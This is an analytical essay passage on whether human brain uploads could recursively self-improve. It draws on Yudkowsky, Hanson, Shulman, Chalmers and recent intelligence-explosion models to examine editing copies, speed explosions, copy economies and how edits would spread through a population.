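Yudkowsky (2002), in *improvement via evolution*, softened the wording to say that a simple attempted enhancement is "probably" a disadvantage. By then he argued that complex organisms can become easier for evolution to improve, because single genes come to control whole coordinated systems. An adult upload might not be able to use those controls, since many such genes act while the brain is growing. Hanson doubted that early upload technology could model brain development correctly. If he was right, an early upload could not rerun the process that built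 its brain.

### Asking why evolution has not done it already

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turns this kind of reasoning into a test for proposed enhancements, called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes a change should explain why humans have not already evolved it. If they can't, they should suspect a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of explanation, and all three apply to uploads.

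The trade-offs that shaped the human brain would be different for an upload. The brain uses a lot of energy, especially in newborns, where it accounts for 60 per cent of metabolism. For most of human history food was often scarce, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. An upload needs no food and has no skull, so it could have more neurons, more connections and more intense activity than a body could support. It would instead be limited by the cost of computing, which a rich upload could pay.

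The gains from size alone may be modest, however. Bostrom and Sandberg report a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) puts it at about 0.4. Squaring these figures suggests that brain size accounts for some 11 to 16 per cent of the variance in ability. These people also grew up with brains of that size, so the correlations are weak evidence of what adding neurons to an adult brain would do.

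Yudkowsky's essay also describes the "Specialist", a person whose brain gives extra neurons to one ability by taking them from others. An upload could add neurons without taking any away. But Yudkowsky suspected that the mind's architecture is tuned to a particular division of resources, so even this might disrupt it.

Sleep shows how easily this sort of explanation can mislead. An upload might reason that it can delete sleep because people sleep to save energy and it no longer needs to save any. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that sleep has other functions, which scientists understand poorly. Lack of sleep badly impairs the process that makes memories last, and an upload that simulates its neurons accurately would have inherited that process. It would be free of the limits that came from having a body but would still have those that come from how the brain computes.

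Another explanation is that people value things that natural selection did not favour. Bostrom and colleagues think that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve people's ability at formal mathematics, because there was little selection specifically for that skill. The changes might leave less cortex for smell or for finding one's way by landmarks, but many uploads would happily accept that.

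Yudkowsky had hoped to abolish boredom and burnout on similar grounds, believing that they stop people from pouring effort into projects that do nothing for reproduction. Bostrom and Sandberg's test requires an account of the change's drawbacks as well as its benefits. Boredom may also make researchers abandon hopeless ideas, so an upload without it might work tirelessly on the wrong problem.

The remaining explanation is that evolution could not build the improvement. DNA codes for proteins that work in water, so no animal was likely to grow fast silicon chips to help its neurons. Evolution also gets stuck when every small step makes things worse. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix, which becomes inflamed more easily when it is smaller. Natural selection therefore cannot gradually eliminate it, but a surgeon can remove it in one operation. Yudkowsky thought that engineers could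 design packages of changes that help when made together, even if each change would be harmful alone.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this kind of move "hill-leaping". A designer who sees a much better design can jump to it without passing through the worse ones in between. He thinks such leaps, together with the enormous number of possible paths, make improvement less likely to get stuck near the human level. An upload would struggle to make them, though, because designing changes that work only together requires understanding how the brain's parts interact, which the upload would lack. The improvements that evolution was least able to find are also among the hardest for an upload to find without a theory of the brain.

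Passing the test removes one general reason to expect an edit to fail, but the upload would still have to try the edit to find out whether it works.

### Trying changes on copies

Yudkowsky asked den Otter how anyone would test the steps from ordinary upload to superintelligence. In *IA vs. AI*, den Otter (1999) proposed that the uploaded person run copies of themselves at very low speed and try different settings on them. The person would then end each copy or merge with it. If a change worked, they would adopt it, make slow copies of the new version and begin the next round. Den Otter admitted that this would reduce the risks but not eliminate them.

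The scheme has practical merits. A failed edit leaves the original unharmed. If an edit makes a copy cleverer and hostile, the original has far more time to think and can switch the copy off. Because the copies start from the same state, comparing them also gives much cleaner results than a drug trial. Hanson had already suggested in 1994 that reruns from identical starting points could make even crude techniques, such as the equivalent of psychoactive drugs, useful for changing what uploads value. He did not recommend the experiments, but he thought someone would probably try them if they worked.

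Slowness is also the scheme's main weakness. Some harms would take three months to appear in the copy, and if it runs at a hundredth of the original's speed, the original will have lived through 25 years by then. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives examples of small chemical differences with lasting effects: common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and a tiny variation in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. It concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses would probably remain coherent, but would drift from the original person much as someone might on long-term medication. Rewriting the learning rule, the clearest example of strong self-improvement, is therefore one of the hardest edits to test quickly.

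Random variation in test scores increases the number of runs needed to evaluate an edit. Suppose that an edit raises an upload's score on some test by 5 points, and that the same person's scores typically vary by 10 points from one attempt to the next. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, researchers would need about 64 edited copies and 64 unedited ones, each tested once, to have a good chance of detecting the gain. A hundred such experiments would involve nearly 13,000 runs of a person.

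Den Otter's gentler option, merging, may not be available. In his blog post *Em Software Engineering Bleg* (2014), Hanson described uploads that split into temporary copies to write software, and did not assume that the copies could merge afterwards. In his 1994 essay, he wrote that merging might become possible once people understood the brain's high-level organisation. Copies that learn different things change different synapses, and averaging them could easily destroy both sets of memories. Den Otter proposed his experiments as a way of doing without a theory of the brain, but he would need one to merge the copies afterwards.

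That leaves ending the copies, storing them or letting them live. In *IA vs. AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that of course den Otter would not mind killing off copies of himself, but asked whether the copies would mind. This is a serious problem for den Otter in particular, because in the same message he insisted that his own consciousness required continuity and that survival came before everything else. Each copy would hold the same views about itself, so a copy that expected to be ended after a failed test would have a strong reason to lie about the result.

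There is a strong philosophical case for giving weight to the copies' interests. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers a person whose brain survives being uploaded and concludes that there are then two conscious beings. Killing a perfect twin is still killing someone, even though the other twin survives. Hanson allowed for a different attitude, in which losing a copy is no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. He expected uploads with this attitude to become more common over time, because they could take risks that others refused. They would be much more willing test subjects, but the original can consent only before the edit, and the edited copy might no longer agree.

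Storing a failed copy instead of deleting it means somebody might repair it later, but it does not undo any suffering during the test. Den Otter also wondered whether free will could be "surgically removed" from the test copies. Nobody knows what one would remove, and results from a mind without free will might not apply to a mind with it.

### Chalmers on extendible methods

Chalmers offers a more general reason to doubt that uploading alone leads to greater intelligence. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because once a copy is accurate enough, further accuracy makes it more faithful to the same person but no more intelligent. By contrast, programmers can usually improve a learning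 algorithm or train it for longer.

Chalmers concludes that emulation alone will not be enough to reach AI+, his term for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He mentions supplementing it by running emulations on faster hardware or in large clusters, modifying them to increase their intelligence, and using them to learn how cognition works in general. He also thinks emulation would plausibly lead to an extendible method within decades of its arrival.

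His position is therefore compatible with uploads that redesign themselves. He denies only that better copying would be enough. But he does not argue in detail that modifying an emulated brain would work, so this part of his case depends on whether anyone could understand the brain, find helpful changes and test them.

### Edits that need no theory of the brain

Some edits look feasible with little understanding of the brain. An upload could adjust the strength of particular chemical signals, as psychiatric drugs already do crudely, but it could confine the change to one region, avoid affecting the heart or liver, and restore the old setting instantly. It could also connect itself to calculators, databases and perfect recordings of what it had seen, at first through its simulated eyes and ears. Switching off signals from a body it no longer has may be riskier. Hanson expected most brain models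 that got details like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong to go mad or attempt suicide.

Adding neurons is harder to classify. An upload could insert them without a theory and let its existing learning rules put them to use. Yudkowsky and Sandberg disagreed in January 1999 about whether an adult brain would wire them in usefully. Experiments on copies of the upload could settle the question, and the experimenters would not need to know why the edit had worked.

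Replacing a module that contributes to reasoning would need much more knowledge, as would merging copies, designing a package of interdependent changes, or rewriting the learning rule with any confidence about the result. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly judges that the effects of substantially raising an emulation's intelligence would be very hard to interpret, since even minor chemical changes alter personality and thought. They would probably be harder to interpret than in an artificial system whose designers control its architecture.

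Most of the feasible edits would give an upload a one-time improvement at its work without helping it understand its own brain. The edits most likely to help with further redesign require a theory of how the brain works. Unless uploads could find those edits by blind trial and error, they would first have to do the neuroscience, with minds not much better than those of today's neuroscientists but far better access to a working brain.

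## Whether many uploads could improve themselves by speed, copying and selection

A research institute can improve without any of its staff becoming more intelligent, by hiring more capable people, buying better equipment and dropping methods that fail. A population of uploads could do much the same, but far more quickly, by running on faster hardware, copying its most capable members and selecting among copies that differ slightly. Nobody would need to know how a brain produces thought. The population as a whole might be recursively self-improving even if no single upload ever became more intelligent.

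### The speed explosion

The simplest version of the idea needs only faster computers. Chalmers traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose that chip designers are themselves programs, and that doubling the speed of computers takes them two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total is

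2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In theory, speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Solomonoff and Yudkowsky were writing about AIs, but the argument applies equally to uploads, since it requires only minds that can design chips and run on them.

Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because either could happen without the other. They could also happen together. If each two years of work produced a machine that was 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast, both intelligence and speed would grow without limit within the same four years. Uploads that could not redesign themselves would get only the speed explosion.

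Chalmers accepts that relativity, quantum mechanics or a finite supply of energy would eventually stop the series, though he doubts that human thought is anywhere near those limits. Manufacturing would slow the series much sooner. After ten doublings, the designers would run 1,024 times as fast and would have about 17 hours to produce the next chip. After twenty, they would have about one minute. If building and physically testing each chip takes a tenth of the original two years, and faster thinking does not shorten that work, each generation takes at least 73 days. Speed could still double almost five times a year, but it would never become infinite.

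Hanson pointed out in his 1994 essay that ordinary computers would seem slower to fast uploads, and that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger to them. To an upload running at 260 times human speed, a three-month wait for a factory would feel like 65 years. Hanson thought that very fast uploads might not be worth the cost of their hardware at first, while most of their colleagues and machinery still worked at a human pace.

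Research on uploaded brains partly avoids this problem because the experiments run in software. At 260 times human speed, a test that takes three months of a copy's experience would take about eight hours of real time. But a researcher running at the same speed would still experience a three-month wait.

The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each took twice as much as the last, the extra speed would only just compensate, and every step would take two calendar years. If the work grew any faster, progress would slow.

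### Hanson's upload economy

Uploads could also do more research by being copied. A copied adult needs no childhood or training, so the population could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware and somebody could pay for it. Hanson imagined someone offering to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. She would accept if the copy could expect a life worth living on a lawyer's wages. If wages were high enough, the copy could start life in debt and pay back the cost of its own brain. She would keep accepting offers until wages fell to the lowest level she would work for. Many other lawyers would then be out of work, and a large share of those still working would be copies of her. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

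This would bring each profession up to the standard of its best available member, but the improvement might be small. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) give an example in which the best worker in a field is 0.1% more effective than the next best. Employers might then copy only the best worker, who would gain a multimillionfold advantage in reproduction, but the profession would be only 0.1% better than if they had all copied the runner-up.

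The market might not select for talents that help with self-improvement either. Hanson expected lenders and employers to favour capable people who valued life even when it was hard and would work for very little. He thought the population would eventually consist of lineages that earned the highest return on their investments, including investments in more copies. Such people need not be good at neuroscience. Because their labour would be cheap, low-wage uploads would also work with fewer computers and other tools. Hanson suggested that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad or become less able to learn, in which case employers would have to return to younger backups.

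Copying would have a much larger effect on the quantity of work. Factories can already make machines quickly, and in an upload economy they could make workers quickly too. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy that doubles about every month, which would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. The world economy now takes roughly two decades to double. The estimate comes from models and the pattern of past economic growth, and growth that fast would require mines, power stations and factories to expand at the same pace. More output would pay for more uploads, who would produce more output. This feedback loop would enlarge the economy but leave each upload's mind unchanged.

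### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, thought that groups of copies could do better than a market of self-interested individuals. His 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, used "superorganism" for a group of related uploads who are each ready to die for the group's shared aims. Such a group could copy and delete its members freely.

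A superorganism could use this freedom to keep every worker at their best. People work less well when they are tired, bored or distracted, so it could save an upload's state at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times over for tasks that take less than an hour. He compared the benefit to a one-time multiplier, since a worker who is always at their peak cannot improve further this way.

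Gains from selection could accumulate. The group would try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, test the results, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Uploads with no theory of the brain would need this kind of blind trial and error.

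To estimate what selection could achieve, suppose that the abilities of the altered copies follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 1,000 copies would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean (about two-thirds of the copies would lie within one standard deviation of it). The best of a million would be about 4.9 above it, so testing a thousand times as many copies would raise the figure by only half. If the average alteration lowered ability by two standard deviations, the best of 1,000 would beat the original by 1.2 and the best of a million by 2.9. Errors in the test would reduce these gains. If the errors were as large as the real differences between copies, the winner among 1,000 would beat the original by only about 0.3, because many of the top scores would be due to luck.

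Repeating the procedure would accumulate these gains but would not by itself cause an explosion. If the same people keep choosing the alterations and designing the tests, the process is only weak self-improvement. It becomes strong self-improvement if the group produces better researchers and lets them run the next round.

Training would also age the template. At 260 times human speed, a four-year course takes less than six days, so a group could complete 65 generations in a year. If each generation built on what the last had learned, the template would gain 260 years of experience in that year, which may be close to the point where minds wear out. Successful changes to the software would avoid this problem, because the group could apply them to a young backup.

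Shulman gave two reasons to expect superorganisms to appear. The first is that some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. In a 2009 survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. The second is that competition would favour copies of these people, because when wages barely cover the rent of a computer, even a slightly more productive lineage can outbid the others for hardware.

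A superorganism could also profit more from its discoveries. An improved upload that copied itself without limit would soon drive down the price of its new skill, whereas a group with shared aims could limit its copying and spend the profits on more experiments. Shulman warned that if an alteration made uploads more productive but carried some risk of insanity or a change of values, groups that refused it might not survive the same competition.

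### Hanson's reply

Hanson disputed much of this in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that a workforce of short-lived copies of one central upload would innovate less. Copies that lived longer would adapt to different jobs, but there might be no easy way to merge what they learned into a single mind. The copy that did best on average might be much worse at each job than the specialist in that job.

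Hanson also doubted that extreme loyalty was worth the sacrifices it would require. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted people to close-knit teams, so making human minds even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Members of a firm share values more closely than citizens of a nation do, which he took as a sign that shared values are harder to maintain on a large scale. Property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits with fewer sacrifices. For example, before an upload makes a copy, it could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

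These are good reasons to doubt that superorganisms would take over whole societies. They are weaker objections to improvement by selection, because a laboratory needs only a few thousand cooperative copies. Hanson himself expected all the workers doing some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained upload. A laboratory might even recruit its test subjects through his contracts, though somebody would have to enforce them against copies that had changed their minds. The problem of innovation is harder to avoid, because a laboratory that copies only one winner in each round loses whatever the other 999 copies learned, except what they wrote down or explained.

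### Joined minds

Direct connections between minds might save some of that knowledge. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a message posted to the Extropy Institute's discussion list in February 2009, compares a society to a brain, whose parts work well together because they exchange a lot of information quickly. It argues that competition would push uploads to connect their minds in the same way, because the groups that processed information fastest would win.

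Sotala and Valpola described how two minds might merge. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them, each half has its own knowledge and attention. They reasoned that adding millions of connections between two brains could have the opposite effect and produce one mind with access to both sets of knowledge. The brain implants they surveyed had at most hundreds of electrodes. For two uploads on the same computer, though, linking a neuron in one brain to a neuron in the other might be no harder than linking two neurons in the same brain.

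An economist and a physicist whose minds were joined could notice a connection between their fields that neither alone would have known to ask about. They would also have less reason to leave the work to each other, since they would have the same aims.

Joining two minds is a form of redesign because it changes how they compute. It might need little theory, though, because the brains could learn to use the new connections. Sotala and Valpola cite experiments in which surgeons rerouted fibres carrying visual information into the hearing region of young animals' brains, and the region developed visual responses. This makes it more plausible that a brain could use undesigned connections. The evidence is weaker for adults, whose brains have lost much of this flexibility. Sotala and Valpola expected a brain to need anything from days to years to integrate with an artificial extension, and they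 left most of the details to future experiments.

Their most ambitious version has several streams of thought sharing a single memory. Building it would require combining the changes that each stream makes to the same synapses, which is close to the merging problem that Hanson raised. Uploads might also refuse to join for fear of losing their privacy, identity or safety, since an enemy could send a deliberately flawed mind to join them. If the technique worked, it would clearly help a group share knowledge and coordinate, but it is less clear that the joined mind could reason in ways that none of its members could.

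### When the gains feed on themselves

More researchers find improvements faster, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. Whether any of these gains would accelerate depends on which effect is stronger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies economists' simple model of these effects to AI software, and the model can be adapted to uploads.

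Let A be the efficiency of upload software, meaning the number of uploads that a given computer can run at a given speed. If programmers find a way to halve the computation that an upload needs, A doubles. The uploads think exactly as they did before, so this is not redesign. A grows at the rate

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The return to labour is λ. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When it is 0.5, they make it only 41 per cent faster, because some duplicate each other's work. The other parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve by 29 per cent.

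On fixed hardware, the number of upload researchers is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows.

| λ | β | λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |
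| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 3.9 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.23 | 30 years |

Progress accelerates when λ/β is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. The speed explosion is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. This model includes time, unlike the earlier calculation with k, but it is just as sensitive near the threshold.

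The model's treatment of labour is optimistic, because it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. However many engineers they hire, they will not succeed within ten minutes, because the engineers must find, install and test improvements in sequence. Only so many researchers can usefully work at once, and raising that limit takes research too. If the limit rises more slowly than the workforce grows, an explosion may take longer or never happen.

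Copies would be unusually easy to coordinate, since they would start with the same training and memories, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes. Hanson expected a lack of diversity to hurt large families of copies in creative work. Trammell makes a similar point about AI systems, writing that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr".

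### Estimates from AI research

Nobody has data on research by uploads. The closest figures are estimates of λ/β for AI software, which researchers get by comparing growth in the software's efficiency with growth in the effort to improve it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of published papers to measure effort, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used the growth of staff at AI companies. Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates, including one for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues and one that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*.

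| Software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| AI models on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Erdil and colleagues' results for four other kinds of software, where the median was above 1 but the difference was not statistically significant.

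The central estimates would still have large consequences if they were correct. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures across three fields to get the λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 in the earlier table. Starting from software whose efficiency doubles every four and a half months, they calculated that fully automated research would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. One reason they gave that the true ratio might be lower is that AI companies' computing power grew rapidly during the period the data cover, so some of the apparent progress in software may be due to bigger computers.

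Uploaded researchers would need computing power for experiments as well as for running themselves, but E in the model includes only labour. If experiments are also necessary and the supply of computers is fixed, each additional researcher contributes less than the one before. Ho and Whitfill estimate that allowing for this cuts the effective ratio to a third, which puts all their estimates below 1.

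Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a stricter case, in which labour is a poor substitute for computing power. An explosion would then require β to be negative, so that each discovery made the next one easier, and they find this fairly implausible. A separate online analysis, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, models this case with a formula under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold.

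Feedback from the wider economy has the opposite effect. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled research in several sectors that help one another and pay for further research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors led to a mathematical singularity (infinite growth) within six years. Uploads could work in almost every sector, so this feedback would matter more for them than for AI that could only write software.

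### How far the estimates apply to uploads

Uploads would have one clear advantage over AI systems. From its first day, an upload could do every intellectual task that the original person could do. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to become efficient fast enough, and also to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't slow overall progress. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, a figure that he says is not the probability of an explosion. For uploads, only the efficiency condition would matter, and it holds in 56 per cent of the simulations.

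The efficiency estimates are much harder to apply to uploads. Programmers have improved AI software partly by replacing its algorithms and training it in new ways, but these uploads cannot redesign themselves. They could look for faster ways to carry out the same neural calculations, and for biological details they could omit without changing the result. The first savings might be easy, because nobody would have optimised the original emulation. After that, any further cut would begin to change how the upload thought.

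Suppose that the first working upload needs 1,000 times as much computation as an equally faithful, fully optimised version. The uploads could then double their efficiency about ten times before reaching the limit. If λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year, all ten would take a little over three years. Progress would accelerate until almost the end and then stop. The estimates of λ/β cannot show where the limit is, because they describe how fast software has improved, not how much improvement is possible. Chan and colleagues accept that computational and physical limits must eventually push the ratio below 1 for AI as well.

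A shortage of computers would hamper selection more than optimisation. An engineer can often test faster code by running it for a few seconds and comparing its results with the old code's. A laboratory that wants to know whether an alteration makes people better scientists has to run the altered copies for what they experience as months, on computers that could otherwise run researchers.

At the end of the ten doublings, the same hardware could run 1,000 times as many researchers, but they would be no more intelligent. Tadepalli doubts that numbers can always make up for a lack of ability, since it is implausible that any number of first-year students could do better AI research than a leading expert. Copying the best neuroscientist would avoid part of this problem, but it would not help if understanding the brain takes more ability than that neuroscientist has. The uploads could instead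 run a few researchers much faster, if the hardware allowed it. This would be better if a theory of the brain depends on a long chain of discoveries, each building on the one before.

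## How fast self-modification would spread through a society

Suppose one of these researchers finds an edit that makes them a noticeably better neuroscientist than they were the week before, while everyone else stays the same. The edit could spread through society because other uploads adopt it, or because the edited upload copies itself faster than the others do, until most of the population descends from it.

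*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an online argument from late 2008 in which Hanson used this distinction to explain why early humans left chimpanzees so far behind. A useful change in the human lineage could hardly cross into another species, so it spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, inventions have also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far ahead an inventor can get. Uploads could spread a change by either route, and most obstacles to one route would not hinder the other.

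### Spread by copying

Take a million uploads, one of whom has the edit. Copies of that upload double in number every 7 days, and everyone else doubles every 30, which is about the pace of the upload economy in Hanson's *The Age of Em*. After t days, the ratio of modified to unmodified uploads has grown by a factor of

2^(t/7 − t/30) ≈ 2^(t/9.13)

The ratio therefore doubles about every nine days. Rising from 1:1,000,000 to 1:1 takes almost 20 doublings, or about 182 days, by which time the edited upload has 67 million copies. Most people would notice this late, because the modified uploads stay below 1 per cent of the population for the first four months. They reach half in the next two months and 99 per cent two months after that.

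A smaller advantage slows the process. Modified uploads that double every 15 days take about 20 months to become half the population, while those that double every 29 days take 47 years.

A modest edit might produce a large advantage if, as Shulman expected, wages barely cover the rent of a computer. For example, if a computer costs $100 a day to rent, an ordinary upload that earns $101 a day has $1 left over to spend on copies. A modified upload that earns $110 is 9 per cent more productive but has ten times as much left over.

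These copies need computers. In the first calculation, the population grows from 1 million to 134 million in six months. If hardware doubles only every 30 days, the modified uploads can keep up their pace only by taking machines from other people. They would hold half of all machines after 173 days and all of them nine days later.

In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman doubted that the losers would accept this. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all specialists in one programming language, who learn that a new language has made them obsolete. Their landlord is about to replace them with copies of Bob. The Alices are numerous and closely knit, and many other uploads expect to be replaced soon too, so the Alices might well turn to politics or violence. A law guaranteeing every existing upload its computer would prevent the evictions. But with hardware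 doubling every month, the modified uploads could still become half the population by buying all the new machines.

Governments could also restrict copying directly. Hanson was sceptical of such laws, at least for cheap artificial workers in general, because the money at stake would create a large black market. He thought that "modest enforcement could maintain only modest restrictions".

Secrecy would not slow copying much, since an employer can hire a better worker without knowing why they are better. Fear of losing oneself would not slow it much either, because only one person has to agree to the edit. An edit that made uploads content with less pay, a trait Hanson expected the market to favour, would spread in the same way even if it did not improve their intelligence.

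### Spread by adoption

Adoption depends on many people deciding to change, and people have usually been slow to take up new technologies. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010, from data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones faster. Spread can be faster within a single community. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 Iowa farmers about hybrid seed corn and found that nearly all had adopted it between 1928 and 1941, though only about a tenth did so in the first five years.

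Hanson's favourite case was the computer engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1968 gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart meant his team to use its tools to build better tools, a kind of recursive improvement. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Most office workers did not use a mouse until well into the 1980s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of users as well as a few key insights.

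Self-modification would probably spread faster among uploads. Nobody would have to manufacture or ship an edit. A cautious upload could try it on a copy, if the copy agreed, and could return to a backup if the edit went wrong. Uploads could also deliberate faster. Those running at 260 times human speed would get through the 13 years that the Iowa farmers took in about 18 days, even if they were just as conservative.

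Unlike neighbouring farmers, who can plant the same seed, uploads may not be able to use the same edit. A change to the strength of a chemical signal could apply to any human brain, but a change to a particular circuit refers to individual synapses, and no two people's synapses match. Recent copies of one person nearly match, so they could share a circuit edit within minutes while everyone else waited for a version fitted to their own brain. Adoption might therefore be very fast within a family of copies and slow between families. Hanson listed shared standards among the things that keep competitors close together, because they make other people's discoveries usable, but human brains have few shared standards at the level of wiring.

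Cost would matter most for uploading itself. In a March 1999 message that Yudkowsky quoted, Michael Lorrey, another member of the Extropians list, predicted that a few testers would upload first, then the people who could afford it, then others as the early uploads affected the economy. Den Otter agreed that the first uploads would be expensive. Once an edit had been developed, sending it to one more upload would cost almost nothing. But someone would still have to pay for all the test runs, and might keep the edit secret or charge heavily for it to recover the money.

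Secrecy could stop adoption completely for a while. Shulman pointed out that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armies have kept some for much longer. He thought keeping a secret depended largely on whether the people involved supported the organisation's aims. The Manhattan Project had more trouble keeping its work from the Soviet Union than from the Nazis because many of its scientists sympathised with communism.

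Hanson expected regulators to take months or years to approve even ordinary uploaded workers. A six-month review would feel like 130 years to uploads running at 260 times human speed, so they would have a strong reason to move to a computer in another country.

People would also differ in how much change they could accept. Den Otter was not worried, because he was already no longer the person he had been at two, five or twelve. He wanted only to stay conscious and reasonably in control. Yudkowsky thought that several changes at once could drive a person insane, but reported from his own attempts at introspection that "the more you practice self-alteration, the less anxious you become". One man's experience of changing his habits of thought is weak evidence about editing neurons. But if he was right, people who had accepted one edit would accept the next more readily, and would become steadily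 less like those who had refused the first.

Copying puts pressure on uploads who refuse to modify themselves. If modified uploads double every 7 days and the rest every 30, the modified will outnumber everyone else in about six months. An upload who turns down a profitable edit on principle may lose their job well before then.

### Uploaded company

The Extropians argued more about a single upload than about whole populations. Billy Brown, who thought the brain too obscure for quick improvement, expected that a lone upload would have "lots of uploaded company" by the time it had finished one crude modification. Four months later, in a message that den Otter quoted, he gave another reason. He thought people would get brain implants long before anyone could upload a whole brain, and would move into software gradually, so a significant fraction of the population would already be running mostly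 on computers when complete uploading arrived.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H: Upgrading*, accepted Brown's point about the difficulty but not his conclusion about company. He argued that a brain uses more memory relative to its processing than a computer does, so a machine with enough memory to hold a brain would have far more processing power than the brain needed. He also expected uploading to require very advanced nanotechnology, which would produce very good computers. The first upload would therefore run at "days per second, or even years per second" before it improved its mind at all.

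An upload running at one day per second is 86,400 times as fast as a person and gains ten years of experience in about 61 minutes. Brown's company would have to arrive within the hour, while the first upload was still a beginner. The table shows how much experience an upload would gain before the next one started.

| Speed of the first upload | One day's head start | One week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
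| A hundredth of human speed | 14 minutes | 1.7 hours | 7 hours |
| Human speed | 1 day | 1 week | 30 days |
| 260 times | 8.5 months | 5 years | 21 years |
| 10,000 times | 27 years | 190 years | 820 years |
| 86,400 times | 240 years | 1,660 years | 7,100 years |

Brown was clearly right if the first uploads are slow, but it is hard to see how he could be right if they experience a day every second. At speeds in between, the result depends on how much work the first edit takes. If it takes 20 years of study, an upload running at Hanson's 260 times human speed needs a lead of about a month to finish it.

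Yudkowsky's figure looks too high for a first attempt, partly because of an estimate in the same message. He thought that simulating neurons "down to the last decimal" to avoid problems might take a thousand times more computing power than a mind needs. If his speeds did not already allow for this, a day per second drops to 86 times human speed, and ten years of experience take six weeks. A team that did not understand the brain well enough to know what it could leave out would probably simulate it this carefully.

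The experience in the table would not all turn into progress either. A person alone with their own source code for 240 years would run short of ideas and perhaps go insane. They could make copies of themselves for company, but the copies would know only what the original knew. Yudkowsky was not worried about human uploads, and used their speed only to argue that den Otter had no chance of being first.

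### Upgrading in step

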